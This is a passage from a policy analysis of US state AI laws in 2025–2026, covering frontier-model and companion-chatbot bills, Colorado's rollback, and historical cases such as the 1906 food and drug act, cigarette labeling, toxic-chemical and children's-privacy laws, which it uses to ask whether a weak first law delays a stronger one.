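The data-center row doesn't show how much the content of these laws has changed. For 15 years, most of them gave data centers tax breaks. Brennen reports that in 2026 Oklahoma required electric companies to make large customers cover their own costs, Idaho limited where data centers could buy cooling water, and Washington and Maine withdrew some tax breaks. Legislators in Maine and New York also passed temporary bans on new data centers. Maine's governor vetoed that state's ban, and as of July Governor Hochul had not decided whether to sign New York's.

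### Why the trackers disagree

Counts of the AI laws that states passed in 2025 vary. Brennen counts 159 and MultiState 144, while Goodwin (2026) cites a Stanford University figure of 150. In *The State of State AI*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found only 11 signed laws that directly affected industry, plus nine bills awaiting a governor's decision that October.

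The totals differ mainly because trackers define an AI law differently. Gluck and colleagues leave out changes to criminal law, elections and public education, as well as bills that mention AI only in passing. MultiState includes laws against deepfakes, which made up 67 of the 144 laws it counted. Only 28 of the 144 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, so a state could add several laws to the larger totals without regulating any AI companies.

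Chatbot counts vary for similar reasons. Brennen finds two companion-chatbot laws in 2025, in California and New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) adds chatbot laws in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. For 2026, Brennen counts 14 states with new "companion-chatbot or similar laws." *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, September 2026) lists 12 states, only ten of them with new laws. Most of the difference is probably due to Brennen's inclusion of "similar" laws.

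### Frontier bills in 2024, 2025 and 2026

SB 1047 was the only prominent frontier bill of 2024. At least five states had such bills in 2025 and at least 11 in 2026, counting California and New York. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the number at "only a handful" each session. Some bills span two years. Carnegie California reported in 2025, for example, that Michigan's was already before legislators.

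Frontier bills didn't decline after SB 53, but the growth came almost entirely from states without a frontier AI law. The number of those states with frontier bills rose from about three to nine. In California, both of the 2026 laws on AI auditors began as bills that had passed at least one chamber in 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, so they continued earlier efforts rather than responding to that law. In New York, Senator Gounardes introduced a new audit bill.

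This is roughly what fatigue within a state would look like, at least until California's December bills. But the comparison covers only two states, and a legislature that has just passed a frontier law also has less left to do. MultiState does report that campaigners seemed ready to take a year off from big political battles and focus on implementing California's law. The Illinois audit requirement passed in May, so any pause was short.

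Chatbot bills grew much faster than frontier bills, so frontier AI's share of attention fell even though the number of frontier bills did not. Gluck and colleagues classify 2.9% of the 2025 bills they tracked as frontier bills and 3.8% as chatbot bills, which is fewer than ten of each. By March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, and its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) later listed nearly 126 in 37 states. The methods used for the two years may differ, but hardly by enough to explain a more than tenfold rise.

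### Why legislators turned to chatbots

California and New York enacted their first companion-chatbot laws in the same year as their first frontier laws. Chatbot laws then spread to at least ten more states, while a full frontier law spread to one. One possible reason for the difference is that frontier risk looked settled, but if a law in those two states reassured legislators elsewhere, it should have done so for chatbots too.

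The comparison is imperfect because legislators in Iowa could sensibly have wanted their own chatbot law more than their own frontier AI law. Anyone can read the frameworks published under SB 53, but California's chatbot law protects Californians.

California is harder to reconcile with a settled-issue effect, because a modest first law on chatbots did not obviously reduce lawmakers' interest in a second. The 2025 law mostly required companies to disclose that users were talking to AI and to respond when someone expressed suicidal thoughts. About a year later, Newsom signed a set of child-safety bills that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). That summer, legislators were also considering yearly risk assessments and independent audits for companion chatbots (Steptoe, 2026).

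The visibility of the harm better explains lawmakers' interest in chatbots. By March 2026 there were 13 lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm, most brought by parents, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that many of the year's bills addressed the same design features as the lawsuits. A photograph in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Maria Raine at an event for the new California laws, holding a picture of her son Adam, who died by suicide in 2025 after using a chatbot. Frontier AI had no comparable victims. California's legislature also passed its first chatbot bill before Newsom signed SB 53, so interest in the subject can't have begun as a reaction to that law.

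Federal policy may have reinforced the turn to chatbot laws, since President Trump said in his executive order that federal preemption should not cover state child-safety laws. By Brennen's count, no Republican-controlled state enacted a companion-chatbot law in 2025, and eight did in 2026. Republicans sponsored 46% of the chatbot bills that the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking in March, compared with about a quarter of the AI bills in its 2025 report.

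But the order also exempted data-center rules, and the number of data-center laws barely changed. The exemption did not persuade everyone, either. According to Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, the legislation that stalled in Florida's House included parental controls over companion chatbots. Brennen thinks both subjects would have attracted attention without the order. It seems most likely that harm to children started the turn to chatbots and that federal policy then made it easier for Republicans to join in.

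### Did chatbots take time from frontier AI?

One subject can crowd out another only if legislators have a roughly fixed amount of time for both. The totals offer some support for such a limit, since the number of bills increased but the number of laws didn't. If Brennen's 109 laws include the 14 on chatbots, then laws on other AI subjects fell from about 120 in the first half of 2025 to 95 in the first half of 2026. The four missing legislatures would explain about half of the drop, and chatbots may have displaced some of the rest.

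The new chatbot laws can't have displaced frontier laws in this comparison, because no state had enacted a frontier law by 1 July 2025. At most, they displaced frontier bills that would otherwise have passed in 2026. Tobey and colleagues list ten states with new chatbot laws, and only two of them, Connecticut and Nebraska, are among the nine states known to have considered frontier bills. The other eight apparently had no frontier bill to displace, though legislators busy with chatbots might otherwise have written one.

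Nebraska and Tennessee come closest to the pattern that crowding out would produce, since each enacted a chatbot law in 2026 but not its frontier bill. Tennessee's legislators were evidently willing to be strict. According to Engine, their law makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation, and lets courts order a company to shut down or retrain a model. Tennessee's frontier bill may have failed because legislators lacked time, or because the White House opposed frontier laws.

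Lawmakers often combined the two subjects, as in Connecticut's SB 5 and the frontier bills with child protection plans. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen in state capitols," but they also found that legislators had increased their scrutiny of frontier models. Attaching a frontier bill to a subject that colleagues already care about may help its sponsor get a hearing.

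The sponsors of chatbot bills and AI safety bills listed in Gluck and colleagues' report only partly overlap. Senator Gonzalez, rather than Gounardes, led on New York's main chatbot liability bill, and Senator Padilla, rather than Wiener, wrote California's first companion-chatbot law. Bauer-Kahan worked on both subjects, with bills on children's chatbots and AI auditors. Newsom vetoed her chatbot bill in 2025 and signed the auditor bill in 2026, so working on both didn't prevent her from passing a safety bill.

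Committee time would be a better measure of competition between AI bills than sponsorship, since every bill needs a hearing, however few other bills its sponsor has. But nobody seems to have published counts of state hearings by AI subject. Data-center bills probably compete less with frontier bills than chatbot bills do, because other committees usually handle electricity rates, water and taxes.

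Bill counts are also a poor guide to how much regulation legislators want. Technology companies have been drafting chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products, according to OPB's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Some chatbot bills may therefore be meant to prevent stricter ones.

### Colorado cuts back its first law

Besides leaving a weak first law in place, legislators can weaken a strong one, as they did in Colorado. In 2024 Colorado enacted the first broad state law on AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. The law would have required companies to take care to prevent discrimination, run risk management programs and assess the likely effects of their systems.

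Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the bill when he signed it. In 2025, senators including its original sponsor proposed softer requirements, but the session ended before a vote, according to IAPP. That summer legislators postponed the law until 30 June 2026. Opponents then challenged it in federal court, the Justice Department joined them, and a court paused enforcement.

On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law before it had taken effect. Alston & Bird (2026) describe the new law as "an entirely new regulatory regime." Engine reports that it relies on notice and disclosure instead of the old duties, and that only the attorney general can enforce it. It takes effect in January 2027.

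In the same session, Colorado's legislators passed a chatbot law, restricted AI in mental health therapy and limited how health insurers can use it to deny coverage, so they weren't tired of regulating AI. They retreated on one subject, where many ordinary businesses would have had to comply. Frontier laws may be safer from this kind of reversal because they cover a handful of very large companies, two of which supported the Illinois audit.

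The delay is the more worrying parallel. Opponents of the Colorado law had two years to attack it before any company had to comply or anyone could point to a benefit. The Illinois audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028, so its opponents have at least one full legislative session to try the same approach.

Other states have also struggled to pass laws like Colorado's. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Connecticut's legislature twice failed to pass one before settling for the narrower SB 5. New York's Senate did pass a Colorado-style bill in 2026 and sent it to the Assembly in June. California's much weaker frontier law, however, became the model for New York's frontier law within months and for a stricter one in Illinois within a year. Advocates who hold out for a strong first law risk that it never passes, or that it passes and then attracts enough opposition to undo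 it.

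## Earlier first laws that were followed by long delays

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so evidence of a first law's long-term effects has to come from older statutes. Four American laws, on food and drugs, cigarettes, industrial chemicals and children's privacy, left large gaps that Congress took years or decades to fill. Only the delay after the food and drug law looked much like legislative fatigue. The other delays had more to do with a ban on stronger rules, powers that failed in court, and a dispute over a different bill.

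Cases with long delays can show how a first law might hold back a second, but not how often this happens. All four are also federal laws, which are usually harder to amend than state laws.

| First law | Time to a major successor | Legal bar to stronger rules | "Already regulated" argument | Settled-issue effect | Causes unrelated to the first law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drugs, 1906 | 32 years | None on Congress | Opponents wanted a few amendments instead of a new law | Probable before 1933 | Industry opposition, little press coverage, a dispute between agencies |
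| Cigarettes, 1965 | 5 years to a stronger warning, 44 to full federal regulation | Strong | Manufacturers used it in court | Little sign of one | Support for tobacco growers in Congress |
| Chemicals, 1976 | 40 years | The act's own tests for a ban | The industry defended the act for three decades | Possible | Industry opposition |
| Children's privacy, 1998 | Nearly 28 years by August 2026, with no successor | Limited | Little sign of it recently | Possible in the early years | Free-speech concerns, a dispute over a related bill |

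### The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906

The 1906 act banned adulterated and mislabeled food and drugs from interstate trade. It didn't require manufacturers to show that their medicines were safe or effective. The toxicologist Paul Wax says in The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* that there "had to be some truth" to what companies were selling, but that safety "wasn't part of the equation."

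Even the rule on truthful labels was weak. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that it didn't cover claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress responded in 1912 by banning such claims if they were "false and fraudulent," so prosecutors had to prove fraud. A jury could acquit a seller who seemed to believe in the product. The maker of Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics who needed insulin, was acquitted under this rule.

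Of the four laws, the 1906 act is the most like SB 53. Neither law requires a company to meet a safety standard. A drug company broke the 1906 act if its label was false, and an AI company breaks SB 53 if it departs from its published framework.

The best account of what followed is Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the 1938 act, admitted he was biased in its favor. By 1933 Congress had amended the 1906 act in only five respects, one of which was to delete two words from a cabinet secretary's title. Successive administrations ignored criticism from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the act. According to Cavers, the public didn't know how limited its protection was until two popular books, published in 1927 and 1933, described the law's failings.

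The delay after the 1906 act looks like a settled-issue effect, since people who believed that the government checked their medicines had no reason to ask for a new law, though nobody polled the public on the question. Congress might have taken as long to return to the subject whatever the public believed. The first national food and drug bills date from about 1880, so Congress had taken roughly a quarter of a century to pass the 1906 act, and there was no earlier law to reassure the public during that time.

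The campaign for a new law began in 1933 and lasted five years. At the first hearings that December, many industry witnesses admitted that the existing law needed amending. They argued that a few amendments would be enough, and that a new law would throw away the court decisions that had interpreted the old one. This is a mild form of the "already regulated" argument, and it had some merit, because companies benefit from knowing how courts will read a law. However, one of the clauses they attacked closely paraphrased a Supreme Court decision interpreting the old law.

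Cavers thought the opponents expected some bill to pass and aimed to keep it narrow while "establishing in the public mind the belief that an acceptable law had been adopted." Lawyers for the trade associations drafted weaker rival bills. If Cavers was right about their motives, these companies were deliberately trying to make the issue seem settled. The companies also feared that defeating the bill outright would make consumers suspicious and lead to another campaign, so they preferred a weak law to none.

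The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was another obstacle. It already had authority over false advertising and didn't want to share it with the FDA. In June 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have given the FDA control over advertising that affected health, and the bill failed in that Congress. Sam Rayburn, the House majority leader, said that in his 23 years in the House, nobody had lobbied harder on any bill than the FTC's members had on this one.

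The FTC's authority came from a different statute, so this wasn't fatigue caused by the 1906 act. But it shows how an agency can obstruct a stronger law that would give some of its powers to another agency. An AI office created by a first law could likewise obstruct a later bill that put a different agency in charge of audits.

Advocates disagreed about whether to accept a weaker bill. When the drafters softened their bill in January 1934, the group Consumers' Research condemned it, and many liberal organizations stopped supporting it. Cavers believed that their support could have helped prevent worse changes later. National women's organizations were also disappointed but worked harder for the best bill they could get.

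Refusing a bad bill could help too. In 1938 apple growers, who wanted to avoid limits on pesticide residues, won a provision that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. The agriculture secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote that keeping the old law would be better than passing the bill in that form. Negotiators then revised the provision enough to remove most of the objections. Reformers could credibly threaten to reject the bill because the old law would remain in force without it.

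In the fall of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a new drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous chemical. It had checked the product only for appearance, flavor and fragrance. Early estimates of the deaths ranged from 73 to more than 90, while The Scientist gives a total of 105, including 34 children. The FDA recovered most of the remaining stock, but its only legal ground for doing so was that the company had called the medicine an elixir, a term for solutions containing alcohol, when it contained none.

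Regulators had to treat a lethal product as a labeling offense. The hacking incidents of 2026 exposed a similar problem with AI laws, because a company's model could break into another firm's computers without clearly causing a reportable safety incident.

In June 1938 Congress passed the new law, which required manufacturers to submit new drugs for a federal safety review before selling them. Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars commonly explain new regulatory statutes by crises and tragedies. That explanation fits the safety review, which wasn't in the earlier bills and was added in direct response to the deaths. It fits the law as a whole less well, because the Senate had already passed a version in March 1937, and Cavers wrote that there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass.

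The 27 years before 1933 are the best evidence of fatigue in these four cases. The final five years look like an ordinary fight against powerful industries. Newspapers and magazines that depended on drug advertising gave the bill little coverage, and President Roosevelt gave other laws priority.

### The Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965

The cigarette law replaced a stronger rule that was about to take effect. In January 1964 the surgeon general reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. That June, the FTC ordered companies to put health warnings on packages from January 1965 and in advertisements from July 1965. The required text, partly reproduced by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, included the statement that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases."

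The commission agreed to wait while Congress considered the matter. *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health* (Klebe, 1979) describes the law that followed, which required packages to say "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." No authority could require a warning in advertisements until July 1969. The law also barred every level of government, including the states, from requiring any other health statement on packages. One proposal, from South Dakota, would have put a skull and crossbones on each pack.

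A group of senators and representatives urged President Johnson to veto the bill because it "protects only the cigarette industry." According to the historian Allan Brandt, cited in Friedman's account of the period, the industry's overall strategy was to get Congress to preempt the agencies. The FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, also objected to losing the power to act. But he supported a three-year pause on warnings in advertisements while researchers learned more about smoking, according to the University of Delaware Library's *Cigarette Labeling*.

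Lawmakers kept trying to regulate cigarettes. In 1967 Senator Warren Magnuson, who had sponsored the 1965 law, introduced a bill to make companies disclose tar and nicotine levels. Senator Robert Kennedy and others proposed stronger warnings, limits on advertising and a tax based on tar and nicotine. None of these bills passed in that Congress.

Opposition from the tobacco states is a simpler explanation for the failures of 1967 than fatigue. Those states had strong support in Congress before there was any labeling law. In March 1964, two months after the surgeon general's report, the Senate voted 63 to 26 against repealing federal price supports for tobacco. Still, some members may have thought that the 1965 law had done enough, or preferred to wait until its advertising provision expired.

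Regulators made more progress where the law didn't stop them. In June 1967 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements also had to give significant time to the case against smoking. The ruling responded to a complaint that John Banzhaf, a lawyer, had brought as a private citizen.

The 1965 act's expiry date then forced Congress to act. According to EBSCO's reference article, the FCC said in February 1969 that it would propose a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising if the act lapsed. This made inaction by Congress worse for the industry than a new law. Congress passed one, and President Nixon signed it in April 1970. It banned cigarette advertising on radio and television and changed the label to say that smoking "is dangerous to your health."

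The weak law therefore delayed a stronger warning by about five years. If its ban on required warnings in advertisements had been permanent, as the House wanted, the industry would have had much less reason to negotiate in 1969. Anyone who has to accept preemption in a federal AI law should want an expiry date, which the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause lacks.

The effects in court lasted longer. The 1970 law barred states, now without a time limit, from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health on the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes. Manufacturers claimed that the two federal laws also protected them from lawsuits over their conduct since 1965.

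The test case concerned Rose Cipollone, who began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1986 a federal appeals court held that such suits would upset Congress's "carefully drawn balance" between warning the public and protecting the economy. Four other federal appeals courts adopted similar reasoning. A jury still awarded Cipollone's husband $400,000, but the trial court had barred several claims based on the companies' advertising and promotion after 1965.

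In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the 1965 law had never barred suits for damages. The later law's broader wording did bar some claims that companies' advertising after 1969 should have carried better warnings, but not claims that companies had broken express promises or conspired to hide the dangers. Manufacturers had thus benefited for several years from a protection that the 1965 law didn't contain.

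Courts could face the same problem with the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in three areas. Under the lead opinion in Cipollone, a state "requirement" can include a duty enforced through a private lawsuit. Unless Congress makes its intention clear, an AI company could argue that "obligations" includes such duties too.

In 2000 the Supreme Court also rejected the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco. In its ruling, available on FindLaw, the Court noted that Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*, the Court found that these laws left no role for the FDA. In 2009 Congress gave the agency authority to regulate tobacco.

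The court gave the "already regulated" argument legal force when it ruled against the FDA partly because Congress had already passed a series of more modest tobacco measures. The court also relied on the FDA's past statements that it had no authority over tobacco, and was concerned that the agency's own statute might require a ban on cigarettes.

The working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53 studied the history of tobacco regulation. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded that weaker federal regulation had blocked more assertive state efforts, and that companies could still distort public understanding when disclosure was the only protection. They also noted that AI companies may not share the tobacco industry's motives.

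Like the 1965 law, SB 53 requires disclosure but sets no safety standard. But SB 53 didn't replace a stronger rule that was about to take effect, and California can't stop Illinois or New York from going further. The tobacco case is a much better warning about a weak federal AI law that preempts state laws than about SB 53.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976

The chemicals law was much stronger than SB 53 on paper. It let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict or ban a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk." But about 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market without a safety review. Companies had to notify the agency 90 days before making a new chemical, but did not have to test it first.

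The EPA could order tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large amounts and many people or much of the environment might be exposed. For many chemicals, the agency therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could require testing. To restrict a chemical, it also had to weigh costs and benefits and choose the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection.

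The EPA's most ambitious attempt to use the law failed because of these conditions. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the agency issued a rule to phase out almost all products containing asbestos, a mineral fiber that causes cancer. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court said the agency had compared a ban only with doing nothing and should also have examined less burdensome options.

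The effort this requires grows quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that a regulator wants to ban 25 products, each with three milder alternatives, such as a warning label, an exposure limit and a partial ban. It must assess 75 alternatives before it can justify banning all the products, and a manufacturer can sue over any of them. The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under this power until after Congress changed the law in 2016.

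The EPA did so little because its powers were weak, but that doesn't explain why Congress waited another 25 years to fix them. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended changes in 1994, but chemical companies had little reason to want them. In the mid-2000s their main trade group, the American Chemistry Council, still maintained that the act gave the EPA enough authority. This was a clear "already regulated" argument, based on powers that the act granted on paper but the EPA had struggled to use.

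Some voters and legislators probably assumed from its name that the Toxic Substances Control Act kept dangerous chemicals off the market. Congress still added sections to the act on asbestos in schools in 1986, radon in 1988 and lead paint in 1992. Legislators were willing to deal with particular dangers but left the act's central weakness alone, so this looks more like delay than fatigue.

A series of developments, rather than a single disaster, ended the delay. In 2007 the European Union began requiring companies to supply safety data on their chemicals, and American states passed their own restrictions. In 2009 the American Chemistry Council published principles for modernizing the federal law. Senators from both parties introduced a compromise in 2013, and the House approved the final bill in 2016 by 403 votes to 12.

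The new law removed the "least burdensome" test, made it easier for the EPA to order tests, and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. In return, companies got wider preemption of state rules. The Great American AI Act draft offered AI companies a similar exchange. The chemicals case suggests that some companies will accept a much stricter federal law once enough states have acted. That is a reason for states to continue legislating after a weak first law.

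The Toxic Substances Control Act is a poor guide to the effects of a transparency-only law, because Congress tried to give the EPA real power in 1976. It is more relevant to the stricter AI bills that might come next. A regulator that had to defend in court how it weighed benefits against catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act could face the same difficulty as the EPA.

### The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998

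The children's privacy law requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. This is a substantive duty, so the law resembles SB 53 less than the food and cigarette laws do. Its main gap is that it does not protect teenagers.

The FTC has updated some of the details. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), the commission revised its rules in 2013, and a second overhaul took full effect on 22 April 2026. But it can't raise the age limit, because Congress wrote it into the statute. New York's AI office is similarly limited, since it apparently can't create a safety standard.

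Senator Edward Markey, who wrote the 1998 law as a House member, is trying to extend it with a bill known as COPPA 2.0. Like Gounardes with his audit bill in New York, he sponsored the first law and is now seeking a second. According to The Washington Times (2026), COPPA 2.0 would apply the restrictions to teenagers up to 16, unless they consent to the collection of their data, and would add limits on how much data companies can collect.

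The Senate has passed this extension twice. In July 2024 it voted 91 to 3 for a package that also included the Kids Online Safety Act. The House didn't take up the package, and the privacy extension stalled because of a dispute over the safety act. Parker Poe reports that Republican leaders had free-speech concerns about the act's "duty of care," which would have required platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harms such as eating disorders and self-harm.

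The Senate then passed COPPA 2.0 separately, by unanimous consent, on 5 March 2026 (Senator Markey's office, *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Senate Passage*, 2026). Any senator who thought the 1998 law was sufficient could have objected.

The House again combined several subjects in one bill when it passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) says the package includes versions of COPPA 2.0 and the Kids Online Safety Act. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the House version requires "reasonable policies" against certain harms instead of a duty of care.

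Several senators opposed the House package as too weak. On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills of its own. Kimery (2026) wrote in *US Senate panel advances online child safety bill* that differences with the House left the outcome uncertain. By then both chambers had approved a version of the privacy extension but had not agreed on a single text.

This recent history shows little sign of legislative fatigue. The critics quoted by Roll Call either want a stricter bill or fear that the House bill would restrict speech and push platforms to check users' ages. None argues that the 1998 law is enough. Legislators may well have thought it was enough in the early years, but social media hardly existed then, and they had much less reason to worry about teenagers' data.

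The 1998 law doesn't seem to have prevented states from acting either. It bars only state rules that are inconsistent with it, and several states have passed their own laws on children's privacy and online safety. House negotiators also changed the KIDS Act to permit stricter state laws. Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, called the KIDS Act "a floor, not the ceiling." Gounardes described the RAISE Act in similar terms.

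Some advocates worry more about how companies would use the new law. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, said at a briefing covered by Roll Call that the House bill would protect social media companies from lawsuits over harm to children. The cigarette manufacturers' success in the lower courts makes this fear reasonable, although the effect would depend on the bill's final wording.

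Fear of a weak law can itself cause delay. Senators who reject the House package are holding out for a duty of care, and the privacy extension, which has much wider support, has been held up too. If the two chambers don't agree on a text before this Congress ends in January, sponsors will have to start again. Passing the privacy extension separately would avoid this, but supporters of the duty of care might then lose a popular bill that could help theirs pass.

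## Earlier first laws that were soon strengthened, and studies of many statutes

A weak first law doesn't always delay a stronger one. Congress followed its 1933 disclosure law for stocks and bonds with a broader law about a year later. California's voters expanded the state's 2018 privacy act in 2020. The state's legislators also required companies to report thefts of personal data, and two years later required them to protect that data.

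### From the Securities Act to the Securities Exchange Act

The Securities Act of 1933 was the first general federal law on issuing stocks and bonds. Companies had to register new securities with the Federal Trade Commission and give investors a prospectus describing them. According to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*, President Franklin Roosevelt said an early draft "puts the burden of telling the whole truth on the seller." The commission could stop a sale if the information was false or incomplete, but not because the investment was bad.

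SB 53 also relies on disclosure, but the securities law was stricter. An independent accountant had to certify a company's financial statements, and the commission could block a sale before investors lost any money.

According to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*, as soon as the act passed, the securities industry called it an overreach of federal power, while the law professors Felix Frankfurter and William Douglas, who had worked on it for the administration, thought it too weak to be effective.

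Roosevelt wrote to Congress about the stock exchanges on 9 February 1934, and sponsors introduced a bill the next day. The 1933 act had caught business off guard, but this time the president of the New York Stock Exchange, Richard Whitney, organized a huge campaign against the bill. Sam Rayburn, its House sponsor, later called the opposition the "richest and most ruthless lobby Congress had ever known," according to the SEC Historical Society. The House passed the bill by 281 votes to 84 on 4 May (Voteview, *73rd Congress > House > Vote 102*), and it became law on 6 June.

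The new law made publicly held companies report regularly, instead of only when they issued securities. It also regulated the exchanges, restricted trading by company insiders and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In return for their wider duties, companies got some protection from lawsuits. Congress eased part of the 1933 act at the same time, cutting the outer time limit for most investors' lawsuits under that act from ten years to three.

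This is a good counterexample to the strongest fatigue claim, but it is slightly unfair because Roosevelt saw two tasks from the start, reforming the sale of securities and reforming the exchanges, and did them in order. Public attention also had no time to fade, because a Senate investigation led by Ferdinand Pecora kept exposing misconduct by bankers while Congress worked on both laws. The Levin Center's *Ferdinand Pecora and the 1929 Stock Market Crash* (2025) quotes a history of congressional investigations that credits the hearings with "producing a string of villains."

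Whitney's campaign also suggests that legislating in two steps has a drawback, because the first law can alert opponents to the second. This probably matters less for frontier AI, because the companies had organized against SB 1047 before legislators wrote SB 53.

### California's privacy act and Proposition 24

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, collected more than 600,000 signatures for a ballot initiative on consumer privacy. He agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed a privacy law by 28 June, the last day for withdrawing an initiative. Legislators passed the California Consumer Privacy Act that day, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it that afternoon. Technology companies disliked the act but preferred it to the initiative, which would have been much harder for legislators to amend.

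The act let Californians find out what data companies held about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Business groups spent much of 2019 trying to narrow it before it took effect in January 2020. Mactaggart responded with a second initiative, Proposition 24, which 56% of voters approved in November 2020.

Proposition 24 added rights to correct personal data and to limit the use of sensitive data. It also created a privacy agency with its own staff, budget and power to write rules. Legislators can amend the law only in ways that further its purpose, which makes it difficult to weaken. However, it exempted some smaller businesses, and several privacy and consumer groups opposed it because they thought it gave companies too much.

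Like Senator Gounardes in New York, Mactaggart treated a partial victory as a reason to continue. But he had the money to pay for signatures, which most campaigners lack. The initiative also changed the bargaining in 2018. When an initiative is about to reach the ballot, the governor has to compare a bill with what voters might approve rather than with existing law, so a strict bill may look attractive.

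The first initiative benefited from the news in spring 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Proposition 24 passed in 2020 without a comparable scandal, so a second law doesn't always need a second focusing event.

### The Virginia privacy model

Virginia passed its own privacy law in March 2021 with the support of Amazon and Microsoft. It gives people rights over their data, including a right to refuse targeted advertising, but it doesn't let them sue. Only the attorney general, who must first give a company 30 days to fix a violation, can enforce it. No agency can write rules under it.

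By the end of 2024, another 17 states had passed laws with much the same structure, not counting California's act and a narrower one in Florida. The Virginia model therefore offers more cases than most first laws do. All 18 states had a law that industry could tolerate, and any of them could have left it unchanged.

At least six of the 18 had strengthened their laws by the end of 2025.

| State | First law | Main additions by the end of 2025 |
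|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 2021 | Limits on the use of children's data |
| Colorado | 2021 | Protection for minors and for biometric and brain data |
| Connecticut | 2022 | Protection for health data and minors; coverage of companies with data on 35,000 residents instead of 100,000 |
| Utah | 2022 | A right to correct personal data |
| Montana | 2023 | Coverage of companies with data on 25,000 residents instead of 50,000; no grace period for fixing violations |
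| Oregon | 2023 | A ban on selling precise location data or the data of people under 16 |

Six of the 18 states strengthened their laws, Kentucky mostly added exemptions for health data, and the other 11 made no major change. One in three is a respectable share, since 14 of the 18 laws dated only from 2023 or 2024 and several had barely taken effect. Connecticut strengthened its law after about a year, before companies had to comply with the original.

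These amendments were limited, however. None of the 18 states created a dedicated privacy agency like California's or gave people a general right to sue. Vermont's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have let people sue some large companies, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it. He objected that it would make the state a national outlier and recommended Connecticut's law instead for regional consistency. OpenAI made nearly the same argument in Massachusetts when it cited the Illinois audit law to oppose a stricter bill.

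Vermont had no privacy law of this kind, so its legislators can't have tired of the subject after passing one. The governor could cite a milder law that a neighboring region already accepted. The privacy laws suggest that a widely copied template makes small additions easy and large departures hard to justify.

### Notice of data breaches

In the spring of 2002, hackers broke into a state data center holding payroll records for about 265,000 California state employees, who weren't told for weeks. That September, California enacted the first state law requiring businesses and public agencies to notify people when someone had stolen their unencrypted personal information. It took effect in July 2003. The law required only disclosure, so a company with terrible security still complied if it notified the people affected.

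Two years later, in 2004, California added a substantive mandate that required businesses to use reasonable security measures to protect the same kinds of information. Legislators also kept widening the notice law. They added medical information in 2007 and online passwords in 2013, and in 2025 they set a 30-day deadline for notifying people.

Other states copied California's notice law after it helped to expose a data breach. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. The criminals had also obtained records of people in other states, but no other state required ChoicePoint to tell them. After other states' attorneys general objected, the company notified about 110,000 more people. Roughly 20 states passed notice laws that year, and Alabama was the last state to pass one, in 2018.

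Of the first laws discussed here, this one best supports the hope that disclosure will produce evidence and that the evidence will lead to stricter laws. The letters were specific, reached the people harmed, and were hard for a company to phrase reassuringly. A safety framework under SB 53 has none of these features. Incident reports come closer, but they go to a state office in confidence, and the public gets only a yearly summary.

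Even so, the requirements that spread were mostly for disclosure. Only about half the states now require businesses in general to secure personal data, and Congress has never passed a national notice law.

### Which disclosure laws improve

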